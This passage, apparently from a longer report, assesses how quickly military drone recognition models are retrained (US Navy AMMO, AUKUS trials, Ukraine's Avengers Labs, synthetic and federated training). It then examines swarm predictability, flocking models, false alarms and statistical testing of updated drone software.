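The US Navy set out to shorten this cycle for its mine-hunting underwater drones through Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). It began the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, over concerns that the Navy's models were inaccurate and slow to adapt (Verdict, 2024). According to Fiddler AI, one of the companies involved, the project aimed to build tools for rapidly retraining the mine-recognition models. DIU chose five companies, each supplying a part, and Domino Data Lab later took the leading role.

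The drones scan the seabed with sonar, which makes images from echoes. Sailors used to go through the images themselves to tell explosives from fish traps. Now a model on the drone does most of the sorting, and sailors review the images.

Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that sending an updated model to the drones used to take six months and now took less than a week. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* puts the reduction at 97 percent, which would leave five or six days. Some of the time is saved because crews can send the model by radio when a drone surfaces, instead of taking the drone out of the sea. The Navy demonstrated the faster updates at an exercise in autumn 2023. Eli Ford, a Navy commander who helps manage the programme, says on Domino Data Lab's website that teams at the exercise collected sensor data,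 trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators.

Domino Data Lab's own figures for how much it has sped up updates vary. In a press release, Domino Data Lab (2024) claimed to have cut retraining "from months to weeks". Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* claims a cut from 12 months to 6 days for retraining, and from 6 months to 6 days for deployment. If deployment starts only when retraining ends, the two together take 12 days. In Stone (2026), *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*, a Reuters report, a Domino executive speaks of being ready "in a week rather than a year", while Stone writes that before the company's involvement an update could take up to six months.

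DIU's figure, a reduction in update time from six months to under a week, is the most reliable, though it does not show how much of that week was spent on labelling and checking. If six months was the longest an update could take, as Stone's wording suggests, the typical saving was smaller.

Campbell, who led DIU's work with the Navy, told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the sea floor for mines. Missions needed ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. These results come from actual use, but they seem to compare a model with sailors who did the sorting by hand. They are evidence for using a recognition model, but one updated only every six months might have saved the same ten sailors. A shorter search is an improvement only if the drones still find the mines, and neither DIU nor the Navy gave a figure for that. A Navy commander said in Verdict that AMMO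 had improved the service's ability to detect targets, but didn't say by how much.

The Navy has nevertheless put much more money into the project than the $7.5 million ceiling of DIU's original contracts. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reports that Domino received $16.5 million in 2025 for work that now extends beyond mines. In April 2026 the company won a contract worth up to $99.7 million. By then the US was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. According to Stone, the software combines sonar with camera images and lets the Navy monitor models in the field, find their failures and send out corrections. It is unknown whether the software sped up the clearance. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment for Reuters, and the claim that drones could learn to recognize new mines in days came from the company.

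Mine-hunting is a good test case for fast retraining because a mine on the seabed usually stays where it is, so a diver or another drone can go back and check it, giving engineers a confirmed label. A truck beside a barn may be gone in ten minutes. Retraining mine-recognition models in under a week therefore doesn't show that an army could retrain its own models as quickly with equally reliable labels.

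### The AUKUS trials

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, claims to have retrained models during a flight. On 28 April 2023 the three countries flew drones together at Upavon airfield in southern England to find and track military vehicles. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) listed "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" among the trial's world firsts, along with the exchange of models between the countries' aircraft. ("The edge" means on or near the drones, as opposed to a distant server.)

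The wording does not make clear how the model was updated, which is the most important point. The drones may have adjusted their own weights as they flew, which would be continued learning, possibly without anyone approving the new version. Or engineers may have retrained the model on a computer at the airfield and sent the new weights up by radio, which would be an ordinary field update done very fast. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* describes uploading reprogrammed algorithms mid-mission, which fits retraining on the ground better. The article also notes that the US Air Force had already updated recognition software on a U-2 spy plane in flight, so at least the in-flight update was not new.

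More than 70 people took part in the trial. The drones were British Blue Bear Ghosts and Australian CT220s, made by Boeing's subsidiary Insitu. The ground vehicles were British tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and uncrewed vehicles, plus some old self-propelled guns and Czechoslovak-built troop carriers that contractors had supplied. Because the trial used only a handful of vehicle types on one airfield, a model could improve a great deal by learning to recognise those vehicles against that grass, but might do no better anywhere else.

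The governments released no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining. They also did not announce how many new images the engineers used, who labelled them, how long the retraining took, or whether a person checked the new model before the drones used it. The trial is good evidence that three countries can change and swap models within one exercise, but not that the changes improved the models.

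Swapping models saves each country from training its own, but a model trained on one aircraft's camera may do worse on another's. The partners also need to agree on what their labels mean, such as whether "truck" includes a trailer. (Who is responsible for a model that an ally trained is a legal question for a later section.)

Three years later, soldiers from the three countries spent three weeks testing a small group of drones on Salisbury Plain. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* reports that operators assigned an area and launched up to six drones, compared with two in earlier exercises. The software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent back pictures. The engineers refined the recognition models through repeated cycles of identification and confirmation, which the department says made them better at spotting targets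 in difficult woodland.

This is closer to the full cycle than the 2023 trial, because confirmation supplies the labels. Confirmation can be very good at an exercise, since someone usually knows where the vehicles are parked. But it rained almost the whole time and the drones kept searching the same kind of English woodland, so the models could easily have become better at finding vehicles in wet English woods and no better in dry ones. The exercise ended with assessed missions that might have shown whether this happened, but the department gives no scores from them. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's defence science agency, called the ability to retrain models in the field and exchange them a "real force multiplier", but did not quantify the benefit.

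### Ukraine's training platform

Ukraine has far more real footage than any exercise could produce, and in March 2026 it began letting other countries use it (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* describes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, which the ministry keeps adding to. The data platform is now called Avengers Labs, and most of its data comes from DELTA.

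Developers send their code for training and checking a model to the Avengers Labs platform, which runs it on data from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence without giving them the footage. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI to Give Allies a Military Edge* that developers cannot copy or extract the data, and that major firms audit the platform's security every year. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*, companies must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there and no sanctions against them.

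Rules that keep developers from viewing the training footage protect the soldiers and places in it, but make mistakes harder for developers to find. An engineer whose model keeps confusing trucks with trailers would normally open the training pictures and check the labels. If the rules prevent that, the engineer depends on the ministry to find the wrong labels. Companies that train on the same data will also tend to repeat the same errors, even if their code is completely different.

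Published figures for the size of the collection differ, mainly because they measure different things. The Ukrainian ministry gives 5 million labelled frames. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* gives more than 6 million detections of objects, including tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Both figures can be right because a frame can contain several objects. The British announcement does not give the number of detections that a person confirmed, which matters more for training than the total.

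Some footage also reaches developers late. Macaulay describes the data as near-real-time, but Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry delays its release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting. She does not say how long the delay is. A few weeks would matter little for learning the shape of a tank, but if crews have just started to cover vehicles in a new way, an outside developer could be training on pictures from before the change.

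The ministry cites its own detection system, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, as evidence that the data produces good models. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) dates the claim that the system finds 70 percent of enemy targets to 10 August 2026. The ministry does not explain how it measured this. Counting the missed targets requires knowing about them, so there was presumably a test set of labelled video, but its seasons, cameras and types of target would all affect the result. There is no earlier percentage to compare it with.

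Counts of detected targets do not show whether retraining has improved the model. Macaulay reports that Avengers detects more than 12,000 enemy targets a week, but that count rises when more drones send video, even if the model stays the same. UNITED24 Media reported about 50,000 video streams for the system, half the ministry's August figure, so detections could have roughly doubled without any retraining.

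The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on the platform. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone adjusts its own course at the end of the flight. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts according to its mission. A wrong label in the training data matters more in the second case, because the drone may act before anyone has looked at the object. Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that the software recommends and the operator decides, which fits the first use better. Margarita Konaev, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Macaulay, has warned that errors become more likely as targeting decisions move closer to machine control.

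### British access

An agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026 made Britain the first foreign country with access to the platform. A month later the British defence ministry invited companies to submit proposals. It will choose up to twelve companies, whose models must be useful to both countries. The ministry is especially interested in drone groups that keep working when their radio links or satellite navigation fail.

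One of the first pilot projects under the agreement turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that can detect intruders at a military base, and another explores low-power chips for future drones, according to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. None of the first projects retrains drone recognition models. A defence source told Rozouvan in late August that Britain was still considering whether to use the Ukrainian data to identify targets. There are therefore no results yet from a British drone with a model trained on that data.

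Some of the hoped-for uses also require data that the collection does not contain. The British announcement mentions hunting submarines in the North Atlantic, but the collection consists of daylight and thermal images taken from the air, which would not help a model recognise a sonar echo. Even in aerial searches, a model trained on images of Ukrainian fields may do worse over Norwegian mountains. British engineers would need some pictures from wherever the drones are going, at least to measure how much worse the model performs there.

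### Synthetic data

When real pictures are scarce, engineers can make artificial ones. A graphics program places a three-dimensional truck in a field, covers it with snow and draws it from a thousand angles. Because the program placed the truck, it can label every image correctly with almost no extra work. Artificial images are useful for a vehicle that has only just appeared, or for weather that drones have seldom recorded.

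Simulated pictures contain only what their makers thought to include. A model trained on them may fail when something they left out appears, such as mud on the lens or a tarpaulin sagging under wet snow. Macaulay cites this gap between simulation and the battlefield as a reason for opening Ukraine's footage to developers. UNITED24 Media argues that models cannot learn about war from simulations alone, because they need examples such as explosions on thermal cameras and vehicles that crews are trying to hide.

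In November 2026, two UK government funds joined a $70 million funding round for Agon, a British company. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield", according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence systems firm*. It intends to train and test military models in simulation because doing so in the real world is slow and expensive.

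A model trained and tested on artificial snow from the same simulator will probably do well on the test, whether or not that snow resembles real snow. Synthetic images are safest as an addition to real training images, with the final check on real video kept out of training.

### Federated training

Federated training offers a way to learn from footage that units cannot or will not send to a central server. Each unit keeps its own pictures, retrains a copy of the model on them and sends only the changed weights. A server averages the copies, usually giving more influence to units with more pictures, and sends the result back:

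w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is a weight in unit k's copy, nₖ is the number of pictures that unit used, and n is the total number of pictures. Suppose three units start with a weight of 0.50 and train on 600, 300 and 100 pictures. Training changes the weight to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.90 in their respective copies. The new shared weight is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. The server does this for every weight, and the units repeat the process several times.

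Sending weights instead of video can save a lot of radio traffic, because a set of weights may be tens of megabytes, while a day of video can run to many gigabytes. An enemy who breaks into the server also won't find the footage. But the protection is incomplete, because researchers have shown that changes to weights can sometimes reveal parts of the pictures used in training.

The units still have to label their own pictures, and this may be the largest obstacle in the field. If one unit labels every trailer as a truck, nobody at the server can see the mistake. If only one unit has snow, an average that favours larger collections of pictures may remove most of what that unit's model learned. A captured or dishonest unit could also send harmful changes. The server can reject changes that look very different from the rest, but a unit's changes may also look different because it has encountered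 new weather or a new type of vehicle.

Ukraine's platform instead has developers send their code to footage that the ministry has already gathered. The AUKUS partners exchanged models, but their announcements do not mention averaging them, so as far as outsiders can tell, this was not federated training. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, writes that armed forces are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield. Federated training suits that aim in theory, but there seems to be no public measurement of how well it works for drones in military use.

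### Does faster retraining give better results?

Taking six months to update a model was probably too slow. If work on a winter model starts when snow falls in December, the model arrives in June. But going from monthly to weekly updates may help much less than going from six months to one. Suppose a model loses two percentage points of accuracy each month after its last update. With updates every six months, it loses 12 points before the next one, or 6 on average. The average loss is 1 point with monthly updates and about a quarter of a point with weekly updates. Switching from six-month to monthly updates therefore gains 5 points, while switching from monthly to weekly gains less than 1. One bad batch of labels could easily lower accuracy by more than that.

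An update is urgent if a new type of mine appears in a shipping lane and the old model cannot recognise it. A force could reasonably keep a fast update cycle for such emergencies and a slower one, with more checking, for ordinary loss of accuracy. How often it would need each depends on how quickly its models lose accuracy in use, which neither the US Navy nor Ukraine has published.

Laboratory results support the idea that retraining helps. In the simulated mountain patrol described earlier, the retrained model recognised snow in most pictures. But the pictures were correctly labelled, and no one was trying to fool the model.

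The field evidence is mostly about speed. AMMO shows that the Navy can update its models in days, and its shorter missions show that recognition software saves work. AUKUS shows that allies can retrain and exchange models during an exercise. Ukraine shows that a country at war can gather and label footage on a huge scale. Some of this has probably improved detection, especially of vehicles or on seabeds that were missing from a model's training data. The size of the improvement is unknown, and in some cases the new model may have been worse.

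Measuring the effect of retraining would not be very hard. Engineers could run the old and new models on the same recordings from recent missions, and have people label a random sample without knowing which model had marked what. The Navy could send divers to check some of the disputed objects. In a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, the defence ministry asks companies for recognition models for a drone swarm and says it will judge them on their actual performance. It then plans to improve the chosen models with feedback from live exercises. If the ministry publishes the scores from before and after those exercises, they would be the first public figures of the kind that were not published for AMMO and AUKUS.

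## Whether a swarm's behaviour can be predicted

Predictability is how well a person with specified information can foresee what a system will do in specified conditions, so the same swarm can be predictable to one person and not to another. In a task auction, an engineer who can see every drone's score can work out which drone will win which sector. The officer who ordered the search can't, because her screen doesn't show the scores. The engineer will also get it wrong if a hill is blocking one drone's radio and she doesn't know. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly defines predictability by how far the operator can tell in advance how a swarm will interpret instructions and carry out a task.

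Predictability is easy to confuse with reliability, explainability and determinism. A reliable system does its job nearly every time. A recognition model that misses every truck under white netting is unreliable in winter, but a crew that knows about this flaw can predict the misses. A result is explainable if someone can give the reasons for it, perhaps only afterwards. Investigators explained why the Orlando light-show drones collided, though the pilot had not foreseen it. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but this is little help to an officer who doesn't know the input. Random events can also be predictable in large numbers. Nobody can reliably predict a single coin toss, but 10,000 tosses will almost certainly give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads.

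Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates predictability from understandability: an AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can follow. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction in its draft rules. The rules require predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to comments on the draft by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

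### One drone's path, the group's pattern and the effect

Suppose 20 drones search the same farmland, which measures four kilometres by three. Each drone flies straight for a while, then turns in a random direction, and turns back when it reaches the edge. Even with a program this simple, nobody, including the programmer, can predict where a particular drone will be after ten minutes.

The group's coverage is much easier to predict. At ten metres a second, with a camera that covers a band 200 metres wide, each drone scans 1.8 square kilometres in 15 minutes. Together they scan 36, which is three times the size of the area. If the drones spread out evenly, the share of the ground that none of them has scanned is about

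e^(−36/12) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

The search therefore covers about 95 percent of the farmland. The estimate is steadier when more drones each do a smaller share of the work, because one drone's odd path affects the result less.

The effect on the ground is even harder to predict. Whether a truck appears on the officer's map depends on whether it is parked in the missed 5 percent, whether the recognition model labels it and whether the driver leaves first, none of which the coordination software determines.

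When US Air Force planners tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, they asked for a flight plan for each drone. But the drones chose their own routes in the air, so the planners had to start thinking in terms of "a box" for the whole group, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount.

### The argument from emergent behaviour

At a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2016, some participants argued that swarms would be "inherently unpredictable" because of emergent behaviour. This is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the drones and is not programmed into any one of them. The number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of drones, so, they argued, designers cannot foresee what the group will do.

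*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a paper for a network of European think tanks, gives technical reasons for this worry. Engineers can check that each drone follows its program, but this does not verify how the group will behave. They usually arrive at the drones' rules by making repeated small changes until the group does what they want. Operators tend to judge a swarm by its shape, which can be a poor guide to how well it is doing its task.

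People can sometimes calculate how a group will behave, even though its behaviour arises from interactions. In the earlier averaging example, three drones that started at 40, 100 and 130 metres settled at 90. No drone's program contained the number 90, but anyone who knew the starting heights and the network could have calculated that height.

The behaviour of some swarms also depends less on how the drones interact. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate a swarm with a central controller as more predictable than one that receives only a goal and works out how to reach it. They think a sophisticated swarm can still be fairly predictable if its drones choose from a library of pre-programmed responses, at least in situations the library covers. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

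The claim about numbers is also true, though limited. In a simple example, each drone is either searching, checking an object, returning or silent. Three drones then have 4³ = 64 possible combinations, eight have 65,536, and 25 have more than a million billion, which is too many to test.

But for many purposes it only matters how many drones are doing each thing, and not which ones. If the 25 drones are interchangeable, there are just 3,276 different cases, which a computer can simulate in an afternoon. A version mismatch spoils this shortcut. If five of the 25 drones have missed an update, engineers have to count the two versions separately, and the number of cases rises to 99,176, about thirty times as many. (Positions, batteries and radio links add more cases in both counts.)

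A swarm can be easier to predict when it has a very large number of drones. Engineers predict how a gas will flow from its velocity, density, pressure and temperature, without tracking individual molecules. Kolluri and colleagues, who steered simulated drones as if they were a fluid, note that robot swarms have lacked an equivalent set of variables, and propose one. Their results matched the fluid simulation too loosely for the method to be used for forecasting yet. The combat swarms in Ukraine, which have three to eight drones, are also too small for averages across the drones to be stable.

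Many swarms can fairly be described as hard to predict in detail, but the conclusion that designers cannot foresee their behaviour is too strong. Designers can't work out a swarm's behaviour from one drone's program, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for deriving group behaviour from individual rules. But designers can still simulate the group, fly it and prove limits on what it can do. Verbruggen writes that verifying a swarm is "not fundamentally impossible", and some experts in the UNIDIR study think people can predict simple emergent behaviours, though not the details.

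### Order and disorder in a model flock

The best evidence that a swarm can change abruptly comes from physics. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, described a flock even simpler than Reynolds's. Every particle moves at the same constant speed. At each step it takes the average direction of all the particles within a fixed distance, including itself, and adds a random error:

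θᵢ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθᵢ

Here θᵢ is particle i's direction, ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average direction within distance r, and Δθᵢ is a random angle between −η/2 and +η/2. The number η is the noise. At zero the particles copy the average exactly, and at 2π, a full circle, they go in any direction at all. To measure order, the physicists added up all the velocities and compared the result with what it would be if every particle moved the same way:

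vₐ = |Σ vᵢ| / (N × v)

N is the number of particles and v is their speed. The result is 1 when they all move in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions cancel out.

In simulations with 300 particles, a dense flock with little noise settled on one common direction. A sparse flock broke into small groups going different ways. With more noise, the particles moved almost at random.

Miranda-Filho, Sobral and colleagues (2020), in *Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model*, located the change more exactly, using about a million particles at a density of four per square of side r. The common direction disappeared at a noise of about 2.25, or random errors of up to 64 degrees either way. Above 3.78, or 108 degrees either way, the particles spread out like a gas. Between those levels, the flock probably formed moving bands. The particles followed the same rule throughout, and only the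 size of the errors changed.

Physicists have disagreed about how suddenly a flock loses alignment. Vicsek and colleagues thought the change was gradual, but *Self-Propelled Collective Motion with Multiplicative Scalar Noise* (2024) attributes that impression to the limited size of the simulated flocks. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* finds that the suddenness depends on how noise enters the system. *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment* (2024) reports that errors in how a particle registers its neighbours' directions produce a sharper change than errors in its own steering. A sharp change is more dangerous for an operator because it comes with little warning.

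A working compass is off by a few degrees, not 64, so a healthy group of drones at this density would be far from the threshold. But density here depends on how far away a drone can detect its neighbours. If jamming halves that distance, each drone has about a quarter as many neighbours, and Miranda-Filho and colleagues found that sparser flocks tolerate less noise. An update that reduces radio power to save battery could have the same effect. The exact thresholds won't carry over to real drones, since the model's particles have no destination and can pass through one another, but engineers have good reason to look for similar thresholds in their own swarms.

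The same researchers measured how quickly a small difference grows between nearly identical flocks that receive the same random errors. After t steps, an initial difference d becomes roughly d × e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. In the ordered flock λ was close to zero, so a small error in the known starting positions would matter little. At maximum noise λ was about 0.5, which multiplies a tiny difference by almost 150 in ten steps.

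A disordered flock is easy to predict as a whole because it doesn't travel in any particular direction. In an ordered flock, nearly all members move together, but their direction can't be predicted unless the designers supply a destination. The flock is hardest to predict as it approaches the gas-like state, when it often changes direction and sometimes breaks apart.

### Limits on what the group can do

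Chen (2014), in *Small noise may diversify collective motion in Vicsek model*, proved that a flock in this model switches between order and disorder infinitely many times, however little noise there is. The proof assumes unlimited time, so it does not show that swarms are inherently unpredictable. A flock with very little noise might stay together far longer than any drone's battery lasts.

Other mathematical results are more useful to a commander. In the averaging example, each new height is a weighted average of old ones, so every drone stays between 40 and 130 metres, the lowest and highest starting heights. Lost messages can change the height at which the drones settle, but the drones still stay within that range. If faulty altimeters add an error of up to one metre at each step, the range can widen by at most a metre at each end per step. Similarly, the auction is guaranteed to achieve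 at least half the best possible total, even if nobody knows which drone will get which sector. These guarantees no longer hold if one drone runs software that breaks the rule.

Physical limits hold whatever the software does. A drone that flies at up to ten metres a second and has battery for 25 minutes cannot travel more than 15 kilometres in still air. A separate, working geofence can keep it within the farmland. The officer still cannot predict any drone's path, but she can rule out areas beyond these limits.

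The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits of this kind on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They can do this only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. The crew of a V2U without a modem cannot intervene after launch, so they can rely only on a forecast and such constraints. The paper lists swarm technology among the trends that could erode existing legal limits, and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

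The UN experts' draft contains a ban based only on effects, covering weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under that wording, a swarm with unpredictable paths might be acceptable if its area, time and targets are tightly limited, but a single drone on a predictable route might not be if nobody can predict what its recognition model will label as a tank.

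### False alarms at scale

As with the grain trailers at harvest, false alarms pile up when trucks are rare, and in a large search they can outnumber the correct alerts. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of trucks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other objects. A swarm shows it 10,000 objects, of which 50 are trucks. It flags 45 trucks correctly and about 100 other objects by mistake, so the share of alerts that are right is

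45 / (45 + 100) ≈ 0.31

More than two thirds of the alerts are wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of false alarms will nearly always be between 80 and 120, and a commander can plan for about a hundred wasted checks without knowing which objects will cause them. But errors often cluster, so forty identical trailers in one yard may all set off alerts, or none may.

In a swarm, false alarms can also change where the drones go. If a drone spends one minute rechecking each flagged object, a hundred false alarms use up 100 minutes of flight. That is as much as four drones use to search all the farmland, at 25 minutes each. Some strips would go unsearched even though the coordination software worked perfectly.

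A small change in the model can make this much worse. If an update raises the false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent, the model's overall accuracy falls only from 99 to 98 percent, but the number of false alarms doubles to about 200, and fewer than one alert in five is correct.

### Three drones with the same error

A commander could try to reduce false alarms by requiring three drones to agree. If each wrongly flags 10 percent of objects and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in

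0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one case in a thousand. But three drones with the same model, looking at the same tarpaulin from the same side, may all make the same error. In the worst case they are wrong together 10 percent of the time, and the second and third drones have added nothing.

Real cases will probably fall in between. Suppose half of each drone's errors come from objects that fool every copy of the model, and the rest are independent. All three drones are then wrong together about 5 percent of the time, which is fifty times the rate found by multiplying their individual error rates. An officer who sees "confirmed by three drones" on a map would therefore have far too much confidence in the identification.

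Drones are less likely to make the same errors if they view an object from different sides or also use a thermal camera. A second model may help more if it is trained on different data. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor, scarce or biased data can lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

An update that gives every drone the same recognition model keeps their reports comparable but also gives them the same blind spots. A force could instead keep the coordination software identical and split the swarm between two different recognition models, as long as the map shows which model produced each report. Leaving some drones on last month's version is a poor substitute, because old and new versions of the same model are likely to share many mistakes.

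### What operators still know after an update

Operators learn from experience how a system behaves, for example that its model tends to mistake grain trailers for trucks at dusk. Critics of frequent updates can argue that each new version makes this knowledge obsolete, but the extent depends on what the update changes.

Adding a no-go zone to the map makes almost no difference to an operator who can see the zone. A new threshold changes how many alerts appear, but the model still gives each object the same score, so an operator who knows the new threshold can adjust. Retraining is more serious because it can also change labels that the engineers were not trying to fix, although the operator's knowledge of battery life and flight speed still applies. New coordination code does not change the labels, but it can change which drone covers for a lost one.

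The size of a software change is a poor guide to how much of an operator's knowledge it makes out of date. Switching the lost-link behaviour from "fly home" to "carry on" alters a single setting, but an operator who hasn't heard about it will expect the drones to return when jamming cuts their link.

Frequent updates also give operators less time to learn how each version behaves. Suppose an operator flies two missions a day, and a new version has a fault that appears in one mission in 20. With weekly updates she flies 14 missions on each version, and the chance that she never sees the fault is 0.95¹⁴, or 49 percent. With monthly updates she flies about 60, and the chance falls to 5 percent. If ten operators share their reports, they have 140 missions in a week and will almost certainly see the fault. A good shared log may therefore improve predictability as much as slower updates would.

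Keeping the old version of the software does not preserve the operator's knowledge of how the swarm behaves either, because a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those it was trained on (model decay). *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassification under unfamiliar conditions among the dangers of AI weapons. After snow falls, for example, the old version may make errors it did not make in summer, and a retrained model may behave more as the operator expects.

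The critics' case is strongest on continued learning, because when a model changes during a mission, people have no time to learn how it behaves. Lundgren and Wood write that such systems almost certainly cannot go through the testing that weapons need. They nevertheless object to making this kind of learning part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it would then be true by definition that people cannot control or predict one. The ICRC says that learning after activation could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature.

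A model whose weights stay fixed will normally give the same frame the same score every time. Its score is harder to predict for frames unlike any that people have tried, and testing can reduce the range of untried frames but can't cover them all. In a joint appeal in 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally unpredictable software" (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023), which is too broad a description.

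### When two swarms meet

All of these forecasts assume that the swarm's surroundings don't react to it, which is false when it meets another swarm. When one swarm turns to avoid the other, the second responds to the turn, and the first responds to that. Each side may understand its own program well and still be unable to predict the encounter, because it doesn't know the rules the other swarm follows. Verbruggen considers emergent behaviour even more of a problem when two such swarms interact, but gives the point only one sentence.

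Verbruggen describes how operators can steer some swarms by adding simulated predators, which the drones react to as if they were real. Another country's drones could have a similar effect by accident. Two unarmed survey swarms on either side of a border could push each other off course, and one might cross it. She warns that an adversary would probably be unable to tell whether such a swarm was armed, and might take the intrusion for an attack.

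There is little public evidence against these worries. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe using swarms against other swarms as an active field of research and cite experiments at the US Naval Postgraduate School, but they report no results on how the swarms affected each other. Simulations can test a swarm against a copy of itself or a guess at the opponent's software. If both sides update weekly on different days, each pair of versions will face each other for only three and a half days on average, so even a correct guess will soon be out of date.

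## How an updated swarm can be tested

A test result is evidence about one version of a system under the conditions tested. Suppose four drones running version 12 of their software search the farmland a hundred times in clear weather and never leave a strip unsearched. The officer then has good evidence about how version 12 performs with four drones in clear weather, but much less about how it performs in fog or with eight drones. When version 13 arrives on Friday, she also has to work out how much of that evidence still applies.

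### What a clean record shows

Even for version 12, a hundred searches without a failure do not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each search has a chance p of failing, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of n searches in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce such a record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

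(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. For a hundred searches, the bound is 3 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number to about 4,700. A unit that flies 100 tests a week would need 30 weeks to reach 3,000. If it updates its software every week and cannot reuse old results, it can never get the bound below about 3 percent.

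Very small samples show almost nothing about how reliable a system is. Swarm Aero (2026), an American company that sells control software for drones, announced that its system had hit 100 percent of its live-fire targets at a US Navy experiment, three out of three. A system that misses 63 percent of the time would still hit all three in about one of every twenty such tests.

The rule also depends on what counts as a trial. A search by eight drones is one trial of how the group divides its work, not eight, so 3,000 trials would take 24,000 individual flights. A hundred searches of the same field on the same dry afternoon also provide less evidence than a hundred in different places and weather, because they cannot reveal a fault that appears only in rain.

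Borghoff and colleagues are more careful than most about what they conclude from tests without failures. They simulated three situations in which their software should refuse to send a drone out, and ran each 20 times. The software refused all 60 times, but they still give an upper limit of 16.1 percent on the failure rate in each situation. (The rule of three gives 15 percent, and they used a slightly different formula.) The runs can't be treated as 60 independent trials, which would lower the limit to 5 percent, because the three situations test different safeguards and the researchers used the same 20 sets of random disturbances in each.

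### When old results still apply

Engineers can reuse an old test result if the update changed nothing that the result depended on, but it is easy to miss a dependency. A larger recognition model makes the processor use more power, so the battery runs out sooner and old flight-time results no longer apply. If the new model raises more false alarms, the drones spend search time rechecking them, so engineers have to repeat the test of how much ground the group covers.

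Engineers can answer some of these questions with little effort by using recordings. Suppose they have complete logs of 3,000 task auctions under version 12, and they feed the same bids and messages to version 13. If version 13 assigns the same sectors every time, the rule of three puts the share of such auctions in which the two versions would differ below 1 in 1,000, and most of the old results carry over. If it differs in 40 auctions, the engineers can examine those 40. They can't learn from the logs how those searches would have ended, because a drone sent to a different sector would have sent different messages from then on.

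A new threshold is the easiest change to check. If the drones stored every score, including those below the old threshold, engineers can, without a test flight, count the boxes that would have appeared at the new one.

Another approach is to give old trials partial credit. If engineers treat each of 3,000 clean trials of version 12 as one fifth of a trial of version 13, the old trials count as 600. Combined with 100 clean trials of version 13, they lower the bound from 3 percent to 3/700, or about 0.4 percent. But the fraction is a judgement about how alike the two versions are, and the old trials contain no information about any fault the update introduced. Partial credit therefore seems reasonable for a small retraining on similar data and hard to defend for new coordination code.

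Groups of drones with mixed software need their own trials. A group of eight may work well when all run version 12 or all run version 13, but may fail when only some have been updated. Seven such mixtures are possible, with one to seven drones updated. Engineers who cannot test all seven can rely on the version check for bids described earlier, as long as they test that it works.

### Regression tests and negative flips

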